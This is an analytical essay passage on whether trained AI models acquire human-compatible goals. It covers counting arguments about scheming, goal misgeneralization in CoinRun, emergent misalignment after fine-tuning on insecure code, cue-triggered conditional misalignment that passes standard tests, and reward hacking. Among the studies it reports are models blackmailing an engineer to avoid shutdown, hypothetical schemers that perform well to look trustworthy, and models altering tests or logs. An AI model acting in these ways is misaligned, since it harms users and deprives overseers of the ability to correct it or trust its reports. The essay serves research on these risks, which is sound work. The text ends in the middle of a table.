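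Belrose and Pope cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues showing that networks can represent the useless functions. Goldstein's group rewarded networks for doing badly on a separate set of examples, which produced "poisoned" networks that were nearly perfect on the training data but no better than chance on new data. Many of these had parameter values close to those of the good networks, yet ordinary training didn't arrive at them and reached 98.5 percent accuracy on new data. If counting functions gave the right probability, wider networks should also overfit more, because they can compute more functions, most of them useless. In practice, wider networks usually do better on new examples.

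Similar reasoning has misled people about what machines can learn. In a 2024 paper, van Rooij and co-authors claim to have proved that learning human-like intelligence from data is intractable, partly because a fifteen-minute conversation has about 10^270 possible situations. *counting arguments and ai* compares this to an argument about computer optimization that fails because the problems people want to solve aren't random and tend to resemble one another.

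The comparison with overfitting is limited because tests for overfitting usually take their new examples from the same source as the old ones. For instance, a 993rd addition problem is much like the first 992. The worry about values concerns a system that has gained power over people, and no training example is much like that. In response, Belrose and Pope cite a finding by John Miller and colleagues that training performance predicts test performance very well even when the test data look fairly different from the training data. One reader noted that Miller's results seem to compare performance on ordinary test data with performance on unusual test data, so they may overstate how well training performance alone predicts test performance.

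### Treating all goals as equally likely

Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, the rule that you should give every possible outcome the same probability if you have no reason to favour any of them. The rule works for dice because people make dice to land equally often on each face. It fails when there is more than one way to divide up the outcomes. For example, if you divide them into "it happens" and "it doesn't happen", the rule gives every event a probability of one half.

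A post from May 2026 uses Bertrand's paradox to make the same point about AI. An equilateral triangle has its corners on a circle, and you choose a chord of the circle (a straight line between two points on it) at random. The probability that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle is 1/3 if you join two random points on the circle. It is 1/2 if you choose a random point along a radius and draw the chord through that point at right angles to the radius. It is 1/4 if you choose a random point inside the circle and make it the chord's midpoint. All three methods treat the possibilities evenly, so there is no single probability until someone picks a method.

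Goals raise the same problem. If "maximize paperclips" and "maximize staples" are separate entries on the list, compatible goals look very rare. If the only entries are systems that help people, systems that harm them and systems that ignore them, helpful systems make up a third of the total.

A commenter replied that friendly goals make up a tiny share of almost any list of possible goals, unless you build in specific information that favours them. The post's author called this a counting argument about counting arguments, and answered with an example from biology. Of all the DNA sequences that would produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse, hardly any would give it legs, but it isn't hard for a selection process to favour legs. The author doesn't conclude from this that we should be optimistic, because nobody knows how hard it is to set up a process that favours sparing people.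 The author also accepts that counting is some evidence, and a reason to be uncertain about what AI systems will want.

The number of possible goals may matter little to the final probability, judging by the commenter's own guesses. The commenter puts the chance that a random superintelligent network would be friendly at 1 in 10^9999, but raises it to about 20 percent for a network that starts from pre-training and about 50 percent after post-training. Nearly all of the final figure comes from beliefs about training, though the commenter made these numbers up on the spot as an illustration.

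The principle of indifference may still apply to goals even if we give it up for behaviour. The philosopher Michael Huemer suggests applying it only at the most fundamental level of explanation. If an AI had a slot for its goal, and separate machinery that would pursue anything in the slot, the goal would explain the behaviour. Belrose and Pope answer that this design is wasteful, because the machinery would have to keep information that is useful only for goals the AI doesn't have. They expect training to produce habits that different contexts trigger, and people may then summarise those habits as a goal.

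Carlsmith replied that explicit goals do explain some human behaviour, as when someone books a flight because she wants to go to New York, and that a strategic AI could have such goals too. That seems right, but it doesn't justify getting a probability by counting possible goals. An AI's goal itself has causes, mainly training. Huemer's rule therefore requires anyone who wants to spread probability evenly to do so over something that comes before the goal.

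### How much the failure of one count shows about another

Carlsmith also defended his hazy argument against the parody. Suppose all you know about Bob is that he went to a restaurant in a city with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian. You could reasonably think he may well have eaten Chinese food. Then you learn that he spent another day playing golf, although the city has ten times as many cinemas as golf courses. Counting would have misled you about the golf, but Carlsmith doesn't see why this should change your mind much about the restaurant. Similarly, someone who knew nothing about neural networks could reasonably have worried about overfitting and been wrong, but still have reason to worry about scheming.

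This is a good answer to anyone who thinks counting is useless even when you know nothing else. It is a weaker defence of counting goals today, because overfitting and bad goals are more closely related than golf and dinner. Both depend on how the same training procedure generalises to situations it didn't cover. Carlsmith accepts that evidence about what training favours could quickly outweigh the count, but he wants to know what that is. If training favours simple functions, schemers might benefit, since they can have very simple goals. If it favours models that behave consistently on old and new examples, a schemer might also count as consistent, because it pursues the same goal in both.

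Another reply is that early attempts to train networks often went wrong, and researchers had to find methods to prevent overfitting. Their success doesn't show that it was a mistake to expect the problem, and nobody has yet found equally reliable methods for preventing scheming. This is fair, although it doesn't explain why wider networks tend to overfit less. Overfitting was also easy to detect. Researchers could hold back some examples, test the network on them and try again if it did badly, whereas a schemer would do well on such tests on purpose.

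In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope say that deep learning is strongly biased towards networks that generalize "the way humans want", because otherwise it wouldn't be economically useful. A critic in the comments called this very misleading. Training has no built-in tendency to do what people want. When a network generalizes badly, people guess what the data lacked, collect more varied data and train it again. Their success shows that they have become fairly good at predicting what training will do, which is useful, but this only works if they notice when something is wrong.

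### Counting settings instead of functions

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher who has made counting arguments himself, raised a more technical objection in the same discussion. The parody counts functions, but Hubinger thinks we should count the programs or parameter settings that produce each function. Simple functions have many more of these than complex ones.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a program has 100 bits of memory and has to fit some points that lie along a line. Drawing the line takes 20 bits. The other 80 can hold anything without affecting the result, so 2^80 settings produce the line. Storing every point separately takes 60 bits and leaves 40 for whatever the program does elsewhere, so 2^40 settings memorize the points. The settings that produce the line outnumber those that memorize the points by 2^40 to 1, or about a trillion to one. If we count this way, we should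 expect networks to find the pattern, as they do.

The comparison with overfitting therefore doesn't rule out a counting argument, but the argument now depends on how simple each goal is, because each extra bit needed to specify a goal halves the number of settings that produce it. Belrose and Pope doubted that reasoning about idealised computers tells us much about neural networks. Hubinger said he had no airtight mathematical argument that deception is likely in real networks, and claimed only that this basic style of reasoning is sound.

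Another critic, who had published two papers built on counting arguments and later came to regard them as irrelevant, agrees that counting settings makes more sense than counting functions. Some evidence suggests that the share of settings that produce a function closely approximates the chance that training will find it. But nobody knows what share would produce a schemer. To find out, researchers would need a much better theory of how networks generalize, including how many ways a network can implement the same behaviour.

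The critic concludes that counting possible goals gives almost no evidence that pre-training followed by training on human feedback will produce schemers, and that people who became more worried because of it should return to their earlier level of concern. This conclusion doesn't cover systems that developers deliberately train to act as autonomous agents, and the critic doesn't claim that alignment is easy.

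### Twenty open questions about a goal

The probability that a system's goal is compatible with people's safety depends heavily on how likely each possible goal is. As an example with invented numbers, suppose training settles most of a system's goal but leaves 20 yes-or-no features open, such as whether the system cares about people it never deals with. That leaves 2^20 combinations, about a million. Suppose also that only one of them is compatible with people's safety. If all the combinations are equally likely, the chance of a compatible goal is about one in a million.

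Now suppose that simpler goals are more likely, and that a goal's weight halves with each extra bit it takes to specify. If the compatible goal is s bits simpler than each of its rivals, the odds in its favour are

2^s / (2^20 − 1), or about 2^(s − 20).

| How much simpler the compatible goal is | Odds | Chance of a compatible goal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 bits | About 1,000,000 to 1 against | 0.0001% |
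| 10 bits | About 1,000 to 1 against | 0.1% |
| 20 bits | Even | 50% |
| 30 bits | About 1,000 to 1 in favour | 99.9% |

The number of rivals is the same in every row, so we can't choose between optimism and pessimism from the count alone. The weights could also make the compatible goal less likely. If it took 10 more bits than each rival, the odds against it would be about a billion to one.

The rival goals may also differ in weight. Suppose the compatible goal and a single rival, such as getting raters to press the approval button, are both 30 bits simpler than every other goal. Each then has a probability of almost one half, and the other million or so goals share about 0.05 percent. In this case, a critic who wanted to change an optimist's mind should focus on the approval-button goal rather than the number of other goals.

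It is also unclear how much each bit of simplicity matters in real training. Carlsmith imagines a model with 2^50 concepts that could serve as goals. The model could give each concept its own 50-bit label, so picking one out takes at most about 50 bits on average. If every extra bit halved a goal's weight, the odds against a goal that took 50 more bits than its rival would be about 10^15 to one. But Carlsmith thinks of simplicity mainly as saving parameters, which the model can then use to get more reward. At one parameter per bit, 50 bits is one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter model, and a saving that small might make no difference.

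Training can also overcome a very large ratio of schemer-like goals to other goals. Carlsmith supposes that the ratio is 2^100 to 1 and that each step of gradient descent can halve the candidates. A hundred steps would then be enough to cancel the schemers' advantage, and a very large training run might have more than a million. But Samin's point that gradient descent responds only to the score applies here too, so this works only if something about being a schemer lowers the model's reward.

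### The agent that ran past the coin

A small video game experiment shows what real training does when several goals fit its examples. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents to play CoinRun, where the player starts at the left of each level and is rewarded only for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers placed the coin randomly, the agent still dodged obstacles well but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

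Pessimists cite this result because the agent learned the wrong goal even though the reward was correct. Optimists cite the further finding that agents became much better at going for the coin when the researchers placed it randomly in just 2 percent of the training levels. As a commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay points out, this was not guaranteed to work. Astronomically many strange goals would also have matched the new levels, and the agents could have learned one of those.

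Later experiments support both readings. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, reports that a standard agent got the coin in 59.13 percent of the test levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50 percent. The standard agent wasn't looking for the coin but often ran into it on its way through the level. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a more encouraging result. When the coins in training were spread over the rightmost fifth of the level, the agent learned to reach coins anywhere.

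More variety doesn't always help so quickly. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent in mazes where a piece of cheese was always in the top right corner, and it learned to go there. They then let the cheese appear in increasingly large areas around the corner, but the agent kept using location as a guide until the area was quite big. In another maze, an agent that had learned to go to a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 percent of the time. The reward had never favoured colour over shape, so this preference came from the agent's inductive bias. The researchers conclude that whether an agent learns the wrong goal depends mostly on such biases, and they expect it to learn a substitute when the substitute is easier to learn than the real goal.

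This looks much more like the case of one strong rival than a random draw from a million goals. "Go right" was easy to learn and fitted every training level. Moving the coin ruled it out, and seeking the coin was apparently the next easiest thing to learn.

The repair also depended on knowing what to change. The researchers suspected that the agent might confuse the coin with the end of the level, and they could safely move the coin. Developers of a language model would have to guess which different goals would lead to the same behavior in training. Some of the situations that would distinguish those goals, such as giving the model real power over people, are too dangerous to try. Moving the coin also wouldn't help against a schemer, which would fetch every coin to look trustworthy, though the agents in these experiments were far too simple to scheme.

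### What a replacement argument needs

A sound argument from possible goals to probable ones must give reasons to think that a particular training process favours some goals over others. *Instrumental Convergence?*, a philosopher's draft, mentions one simple reason, which is that a system trained for some task is more likely to want to do that task than any of the countless other things it could want. This is plausible, but the coin agent shows that the system may end up wanting something that merely coincided with the task in training.

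Carlsmith tries to supply a reason in the case of scheming. A schemer has to work out that behaving well serves its plans, and keep checking whether the time has come to act. He imagines a network limited to fewer than 10,000 sequential steps of computation per input. If the schemer's extra reasoning takes at least ten of them, it uses at least 0.1 percent of the available computation. He estimates that representing a concept like honesty takes at most 0.0001 percent of the network's parameters, so the schemer probably loses more by its extra reasoning than it saves by having a simpler goal. Carlsmith doesn't put much trust in these numbers, and the extra reasoning might put the schemer at very little disadvantage if the network could do it alongside its other work.

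Belrose and Pope offer a different reason to think scheming is unlikely. Networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change slightly, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour dramatically when it sees a subtle sign that it can escape. This is the right kind of argument, but they give it only a few lines before concluding that the chance of scheming emerging spontaneously is perhaps 0.1 percent or less. Refuting the counting argument can't justify such a low figure, because it only removes one reason to think bad goals are likely.

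Anyone who argues for either conclusion therefore has to say which goals a given kind of training makes easier to reach, and by how much. Their account should also fit the cases where we know the answer, including networks that learn to add and agents that run past coins. Optimists about human data have to explain why pre-training on human text, or post-training on human feedback, makes compatible goals easier to reach than the closest alternatives, while pessimists have to explain why it makes one of those alternatives easier to reach.

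## Examine the experiments on values acquired from human text and feedback

The agents that ran past the coin had learned nothing about people, so their mistakes are weak evidence about language models. Experiments on language models test the optimists' explanation more directly. An experiment can test whether a model represents human values, whether it acts on them by default, or whether it keeps acting on them under pressure, but few test more than one of these.

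### What models know about people

Language models can judge morality much as people do. In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) wrote sentences about 17 actions, from donating a kidney to selling fake cancer drugs, each in four versions with increasingly many grammatical errors. People and models rated the sentences for morality and grammar. For the three models compared most closely with people, the moral ratings correlated with the human ones at 0.91 to 0.98. Agreement is easier to reach on actions this extreme than on hard cases.

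The models were worse than people at separating morality from other kinds of approval. On a scale from −10 to 10, Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, gave a grammar score of −3.77 to a grammatically correct sentence about someone abandoning their children at a rest stop. People's grammar ratings barely depended on morality.

Knowing what people approve of is also different from knowing what they do. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 base models with post-trained versions from the same developers, using 10,050 decisions that people had made in games of bargaining, persuasion and price negotiation, and in repeated games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. The models predicted these decisions rather than playing the games. For each decision, the researchers gave a model the rules and the history so far, then recorded the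 probability it assigned to each choice. The model whose probabilities correlated better with the real choices counted as the better predictor.

Base models won 213 of the 235 valid comparisons. They still won by five to one when both models received identical plain text, so the prompt format doesn't explain the result. But post-trained models were better at predicting games that people play only once (57 wins to 14) and choices between lotteries (62 to 28). They also led in the first round of the bargaining, persuasion and negotiation games, before the players had any history, so post-training had not simply damaged the models. Shapira and his co-authors think it shifts a model's predictions towards behaviour that people endorse, which works until the players start to bluff and retaliate.

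The mathematics of training on human feedback suggests why. The objective in the discussion of learned faces, which rewards a high score and penalises moving away from the original model, has a known best solution:

π*(x) ∝ π₀(x) × exp(r(x)/β).

Here π₀(x) is the probability that the original model gives answer x, and r(x) is the answer's score. Suppose β is 1, the original model is equally likely to give a forgiving answer or a vengeful one, and the reward model scores the forgiving one 3 points higher. Training then multiplies the odds of the forgiving answer by e³, or about 20, so the vengeful answer's probability falls to about 5 percent.

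This fits Cosmos Institute's picture of a "normative prior" that post-training reshapes. But the experiment supports only the claim that models represent human behaviour and norms. A model that predicts people will share fairly may not share fairly itself. The people in the experiment also played against language models, although nobody told them this for certain, and all 120 pairs consisted of open models.

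### Guessing the value behind a choice

Human feedback can be ambiguous in the same way as the coin that was always on the right. Suppose a patient keeps choosing doctors who take time to explain the options, and these doctors all happen to practise family medicine. An assistant could learn from her choices either that she values explanations or that she likes family doctors.

Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Value Benchmark*. They showed each model 5, 20 or 40 choices by a user who always preferred, for example, formally worded options that avoided harm to informally worded ones that promoted justice. They then swapped the styles and asked the model which option the user would choose. Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta chose the option with the user's preferred value in 30 percent of about 105,000 trials and the one with the preferred style in the rest. Every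 model scored below the 50 percent expected from guessing, and larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones. In follow-up tests, telling the models to go by the deeper value raised the figure to only 33 percent, and having them reason step by step lowered it to 25 percent.

The result is less damning than it looks. The user's earlier choices fit both rules perfectly, so a model that followed the style made no logical mistake. Ashkinaze and his co-authors grant that it isn't always reasonable to infer the value rather than the style, because values are harder to see. The models matched options to values well when told which values to look for, so their difficulty seems to be working out on their own which value explains a choice.

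The benchmark also tests what a model infers about a stranger from a single prompt. It involves no training and doesn't examine the model's own motives, so it doesn't directly test any of the three senses of "learned human values". It does count against the assumption that a model will naturally read feedback as evidence of the value behind it. However, the test is a worst case, because the value and the style always occur together in the examples. A few exceptions helped the coin agents a great deal, and real feedback probably contains many.

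### Where default behaviour comes from

In 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported that models from many developers sometimes took harmful actions in fictional tests, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Claude 4 did this. They considered whether training might have accidentally rewarded such behaviour, or whether the model might have generalised badly from training in other skills, but concluded that a gap in its safety training was largely responsible. That training consisted almost entirely of chat, whereas the test let the model use tools and act by itself. They think the model fell back on pre-training in this unfamiliar setting, treating the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and continuing it as stories about AI tend to go, probably because it had learned from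 science fiction.

Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often in a sabotage test when the AI in the scenario wasn't called Claude, which suggests that its safety training was partly tied to the Claude character. The researchers also trained a base model on documents about Anthropic's constitution (its written principles for Claude) and stories about AIs that behave well. This cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories weren't about blackmail.

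So the text a model learns from can change how it acts by default, which is part of what optimists claim. But here the model seems to have learned blackmail from human text, and language models following a company's instructions wrote the text that reduced the blackmail.

Kutasov and his co-authors trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant turned down temptations very like those in the tests, but the average rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22 to 15 percent. When the assistant in the transcripts also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3 percent. A larger set of these transcripts, with 85 million tokens (short fragments of text), lowered it to about 1 percent. The researchers got the same improvement from just 3 million tokens of conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks the assistant for advice.

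The last result is the most encouraging for an optimist, because the model learned from giving advice and then behaved better when it had to act. In a smaller model, the benefits of the constitution documents also lasted through further reinforcement learning. This was only a mild test, because the reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour. Kutasov and his co-authors don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in training that encourages cheating. Anthropic was also testing its own models. Claude Opus 4.5 never misbehaved in these scenarios, but the researchers say they can't rule out other scenarios in which it would.

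OpenAI tested a similar idea and got a much weaker result. Tice and colleagues found in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) that training on documents about misbehaving AIs makes a model choose worse actions, while documents about well-behaved AIs may help. In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026), Korbak and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the experiment on a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. After pre-training, one copy of the model was trained on 230,000 documents about AIs that chose well, and another on 230,000 about AIs that chose badly. A third copy skipped this stage. All three then went through the same training in mathematics, programming and reasoning, with no safety training.

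On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the three copies ranked in the expected order. On most chat tests, the copies that had learned from good and bad examples no longer differed. The copy with bad examples did better on a test of concern for human well-being, while the copy with good examples did better on blackmail. Both scored at least as well as the copy that had seen neither. When the models worked as agents, their average scores did not differ significantly.

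OpenAI suggests that stories about bad AIs help because any text about alignment makes the subject more salient to a model, which then learns good behaviour more quickly later. This is a guess, and OpenAI trained only one model for each condition, so some of the odd differences may be chance. The documents may also have been too few or of the wrong kind.

The two companies' findings conflict less than they seem to. Blackmail was the main test in Anthropic's story experiments and one of the few on which OpenAI's good stories beat its bad ones. Anthropic's documents also described the character the model would later play and gave reasons for its conduct, whereas OpenAI's described unrelated fictional AIs. In another experiment, Anthropic trained models on documents explaining a set of principles and then fine-tuned them on examples. This worked better than fine-tuning on the examples alone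 at every dataset size tried, from 1,250 to 80,000 examples. Documents may therefore help mainly by changing what a model learns from later training. If so, pre-training on human text can make good values easier to teach without making those values determine what an agent does.

### How one value affects the others

Optimists usually expect a model that learns one good value to acquire others too, so that learning honesty also makes it more considerate. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*. They took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution, trained four open base models on one value at a time, and measured how each model's behaviour changed on the other values.

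Suppose a model follows value 2 in a fraction a of test cases before training on value 1, and in a fraction a′ afterwards. The effect of value 1 on value 2 is

G = (a′ − a)/(1 − a) if a′ is at least a, and G = (a′ − a)/a if it is lower.

A rise from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half the remaining gap and gives G = 0.5, while a fall from 0.6 to 0.3 gives −0.5.

The similarity between the written descriptions of two values barely predicted G, with a correlation of only 0.05 with the measured effects. Comparing the model's internal activity as it applied the two values worked much better, with a correlation of 0.45. A developer who reads two principles and thinks that one will support the other could therefore easily be wrong. Liu et al. cite an earlier finding that models trained to be more empathetic became more likely to promote conspiracy theories.

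The models arranged the values in similar ways, with an average correlation of 0.84 across models and training methods. This suggests the arrangement comes from something the models share, which may well be human text. The results are good evidence that models represent values in an orderly way, and that training on one value changes default behaviour on others, though not always for the better.

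Liu and his co-authors also tested values under mild pressure. They trained 64 versions of one model, each on six values, then inserted a reply into the conversation that made the assistant appear to have broken its principles. Models whose six values were more alike internally were more likely to return to them, but the correlation was modest (0.43), and one planted reply is much weaker pressure than a determined attack. Internal agreement also doesn't guarantee good values, since a paperclip maximizer's values would be very consistent.

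Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence that good behaviour can spread. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, they used reinforcement learning at OpenAI to strengthen beneficial traits in realistic situations. They report improvements on dozens of tests, including in areas outside the training, and say that the gains persisted under adversarial pressure. This is evidence of good default behaviour and some persistence under pressure in a model that developers deliberately trained towards good traits. It does not show that learning from people produces such traits by itself.

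### Emergent misalignment

Bad behaviour can spread too. Emergent misalignment is broadly harmful behaviour that appears after developers train a model on a narrow flawed task. Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 programming requests, each with an answer that contained a security flaw and no warning about it. The model went on to praise Nazis, lie and give dangerous medical advice, although nothing in the new data concerned politics or medicine.

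Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced the same effect at OpenAI by training models on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. A model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme when asked for quick ways to make money. The effect was about as strong in a version of GPT-4o without safety training as in the safety-trained version, so the wrong advice did more than remove a habit of refusing.

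It also appeared in a reasoning model trained by reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded wrong answers. Because a reward is a single number and carries much less information than a written answer, the researchers suspected that training was drawing on something already in the model.

To find it, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into features, and compared GPT-4o before and after the bad training. They call the feature that best controlled the misbehaviour a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and suppressing it made the misaligned versions behave better. The pre-training text that activates this feature most strongly includes quotations from morally questionable characters. Some of the reasoning models wrote about adopting a "bad boy persona" before they answered.

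Evans gave a similar explanation to the podcast host Zershaaneh Qureshi in the summer of 2026. A chatbot plays the character of an assistant, and training on insecure code changes that character. An assistant that sabotages Python code but is kind and honest about everything else would be a very strange person, and human writing contains few people like that. A generally malicious character is more familiar and fits the insecure code just as well. Evans says this isn't a full explanation, since networks can learn narrow habits.

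Training examples can teach bad values even when each one looks harmless. Evans's team trained a model on 90 harmless facts about a person, such as his favourite composer, that together matched Adolf Hitler. The model began to call itself Hitler and express his political views, which the researchers had kept out of the data. It could do this because it already knew about Hitler from pre-training.

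### Remedies that hide the problem

Emergent misalignment may be harder to reverse than it first seemed. Wang and colleagues found that 200 good examples completely suppressed it in a model that had learned to write insecure code. But *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) showed that a model can pass the usual tests and still misbehave when a prompt resembles the bad data.

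In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes. Four-fifths were ordinary, and the rest were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When the researchers changed "a road trip" to "a fishing trip" in a message from a bored user, 8.7 percent of the answers were misaligned. When they asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry, 4.3 percent were.

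The effect was larger when they mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. They asked the same questions with and without an instruction to format the answer as Python code.

| Model | Share of insecure code in training | Misaligned answers, no instruction | Misaligned answers, code instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | under 0.4% | 25.0% |
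| GPT-4.1 | 20% | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | under 2.1% | 43.3% |

These are averages over at least three training runs for each mixture. Reducing the insecure code from 90 to 20 percent of the data made little difference to GPT-4o when the prompt contained the cue. Even models trained on data with 5 percent insecure code showed some misalignment.

Training on good examples afterwards had the same weakness. After 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations, models could look aligned on the standard questions but still misbehave when a prompt hinted at code. Wang's team had reported a full recovery based on tests without such cues.

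A third remedy is inoculation prompting, which adds a note to the bad training examples saying that the behaviour is acceptable there. The note is meant to give an innocent explanation for the behaviour, so that the model doesn't learn that its own character is bad. Dubiński and his co-authors found that this also removed misalignment from ordinary tests, but prompts worded like the note could bring it back, even when they meant the opposite. Misalignment was lower, but did not disappear, when the training answers came from the model itself or included its reasoning.

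The remedies still help, because they make bad behaviour rarer. But developers can find the remaining cases only if they guess the cue, and few people would think to test a chatbot with questions about fishing.

### Fragile values or a familiar villain?

Emergent misalignment looks like strong evidence against the idea that models keep human values under pressure. GPT-4o had been trained on human text and feedback, yet further training on a few thousand examples of bad code was enough to make it praise Nazis. This failure is worse than the one Cosmos Institute describes, where hostile retraining can undo post-training, because nobody had trained GPT-4o to be hostile in general, and a company could include bad code in its data by accident.

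An optimist can point out that good examples move a model back quite easily, but she needs values that are more stable than that, and Dubiński's results suggest that the return is incomplete. An experiment by Wang and his co-authors gives her a better reply. Flawed answers written by people produced broad misalignment only when the model had also become slightly incoherent or was slightly misaligned to begin with. Most of the dramatic results come from deliberately wrong answers written by language models, so they may overstate how often a real dataset would cause broad misalignment.

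The other reading concerns the character that replaced the assistant. Countless goals are consistent with writing insecure code, so if we reasoned by counting them, we would expect a strange one. In the interview with Qureshi, Evans mentions the paperclip maximizer as one of the many ways for an AI to be bad. But his team's models became villains of a kind familiar from novels and history. Human text seems to have determined which characters the training could easily produce. This supports the optimists' claim that pre-training matters a great deal, and makes a random alien goal look less likely.

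This is little comfort, since Hitler's values were human too. The tests would also have been poor at detecting any other kind of failure, because Wang's graders looked for malicious intent and illegal or unethical suggestions. A model whose only hidden goal was to make paperclips could have passed by giving sensible advice on making money.

The two readings are compatible, and together they should change an optimist's worries. The character that post-training produces is easier to replace than she might have hoped, and the characters a model could most easily adopt instead include some of the worst people have written about. The blackmail results fit this too. Nobody had fine-tuned Claude 4 on insecure code, but when its safety training didn't cover a situation, it apparently fell back on acting like the sort of AI found in fiction.

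### A real failure and an imagined one

Critics of optimism can now cite trained models that misbehave, not just imagined machines. A trained model's existence shows that such an agent is possible, which a thought experiment needs a separate argument to establish. For example, training on bad code has repeatedly led to praise for Nazis, in several models.

Researchers can also repeat the experiment and count. The 22.3 percent in the table estimates

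P(misaligned answer | this model, this mixture of data, this kind of prompt).

An imagined machine provides no such number. The paperclip maximizer fails every time because Bostrom described it that way.

The measured rate applies only to the test conditions. Suppose one conversation in a thousand contained a cue like the code instruction, and the model in the table's first row gave a misaligned answer in 22.3 percent of those. The cues would then cause about one misaligned answer per 4,500 conversations. But nobody knows how common such cues are, and Betley's team designed the questions to draw out bad answers, so the rate in ordinary use could be much lower.

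A rate across answers is also different from a rate across trained systems. Asking one model the same question 100 times shows how consistently that model behaves, but to learn how often training goes wrong, researchers have to repeat the training, which is expensive. Dubiński's team trained three to six models for each of its mixtures of code and conversation, while OpenAI trained one for each condition in its story experiment. Optimism about human data concerns how many trained systems will have compatible values, and a handful of runs is too few to distinguish a 90 percent chance of success from a 70 percent one.

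Small tests can miss rare failures. Evans says that even a 1-in-1,000 chance of seriously misaligned behaviour would matter if a billion people used a chatbot every month. Suppose a tester asks a model eight questions 100 times each. If every answer has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being misaligned, the test will find no misaligned answers about 45 percent of the time (0.999^800).

For a real failure to count against an optimist's view, it also has to come from the kind of training she means. Emergent misalignment follows training on sabotage, which her claim didn't cover, so it mainly counts against her view if she expected learned values to survive such training, or if ordinary training data contains similar flaws. Claude 4's blackmail is closer to a direct counterexample, because Anthropic had trained that model on human text and feedback in order to release it. But the researchers designed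 the scenarios to elicit harmful behavior, and a model that takes a harmful option in 22 percent of such trials might almost never do so in ordinary use.

With real models, researchers can also change one thing and see what happens. They can rename the AI in a story, suppress a feature or take the fish out of a question. This is how they found evidence that the misbehaviour came from characters in the training text, which gave Anthropic something to fix. But they can do this only with models that exist. None of the models in these experiments was powerful enough to take control from people, so the rates don't show how a system would behave once it could.

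## Examine whether training for results pulls models away from those values

Developers train language models on documents and demonstrations, but they also reward the models for completing tasks. Critics can use this to argue directly against optimism about values learned from human data.

Training for results rewards only the outcome. If a model can pass the check more often by cheating than by doing the work, training makes cheating more common and strengthens whatever in the model produces it. That could be a narrow habit or something broader, such as a tendency to seek a passing grade regardless of what anyone intended. The model need not have learned this tendency from human writing, at least not at that strength. The more training of this kind a model receives, the less its behaviour may depend on the text it first learned from.

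Developers have good reason to keep adding such training. The programmer Simon Willison points out that the more tasks they can include in it, the more generally capable the model becomes. Garriga-Alonso, an optimist, also expects models to go through more and more reinforcement learning. If they are right, reinforcement learning will probably make up a growing share of training.

### What the score leaves out

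A score can't capture everything people want from an answer. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, write r*(x, y) for how good an answer y to a prompt x really is, and r̃(x, y) for the score it receives. They call the difference the proxy gap:

Δ(x, y) = r*(x, y) − r̃(x, y).

Reward hacking happens when training shifts a model towards answers that score well but have little real value. For example, a valid proof and a fabricated one may both end in the right answer and receive the same score, although only the valid one is useful.

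Each method of post-training has its own version of the gap. When people rate answers, the reward model reduces their varied judgements to a single number, which an authoritative tone or neat formatting can raise. An AI grader passes on its own blind spots. Automatic checks are narrow, though they look more objective. The survey predicts that more capable models will exploit the gap in more ambitious ways, moving from padding and flattery to invented reasoning, then to exploiting the grader's biases, and finally to altering the tests or the logs.

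Wang and his co-authors go further and call reward hacking inevitable when developers optimize against a compressed score. Their argument doesn't quite establish that. Equal scores for honest and dishonest work don't tell us which kind the model will produce. The best solution to the usual training objective, which penalises moving away from the original model, implies that for any two answers a and b

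π*(a)/π*(b) = [π₀(a)/π₀(b)] × exp((r̃(a) − r̃(b))/β).

If honest and fabricated proofs score equally, the last factor is 1 and training doesn't change the ratio between them. A model that began with 99 honest proofs for every fabricated one would still produce them in that ratio. In this idealised calculation, a blind spot in the check makes the model less honest only if cheating scores higher than honest work.

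### Selecting from what is already there

Optimists reply, in Cosmos Institute's version, that later training selects among dispositions the model has already learned from people. The formula partly supports this view, since it includes the starting probabilities, and an answer that began with a probability of zero would stay at zero.

But selection can change a model greatly. Suppose a model cheats in one attempt out of 10,000, passing a check earns a reward of 1 and failing earns 0, and β is 0.1. Training then multiplies the odds of any passing answer, relative to a failing one, by e^10, or about 22,000. The table shows what happens with these invented numbers on a task the model can solve honestly half the time and on one that nobody can solve.

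| Task | What the model does | Chance before training | Chance after training |
|---|---|---|---|
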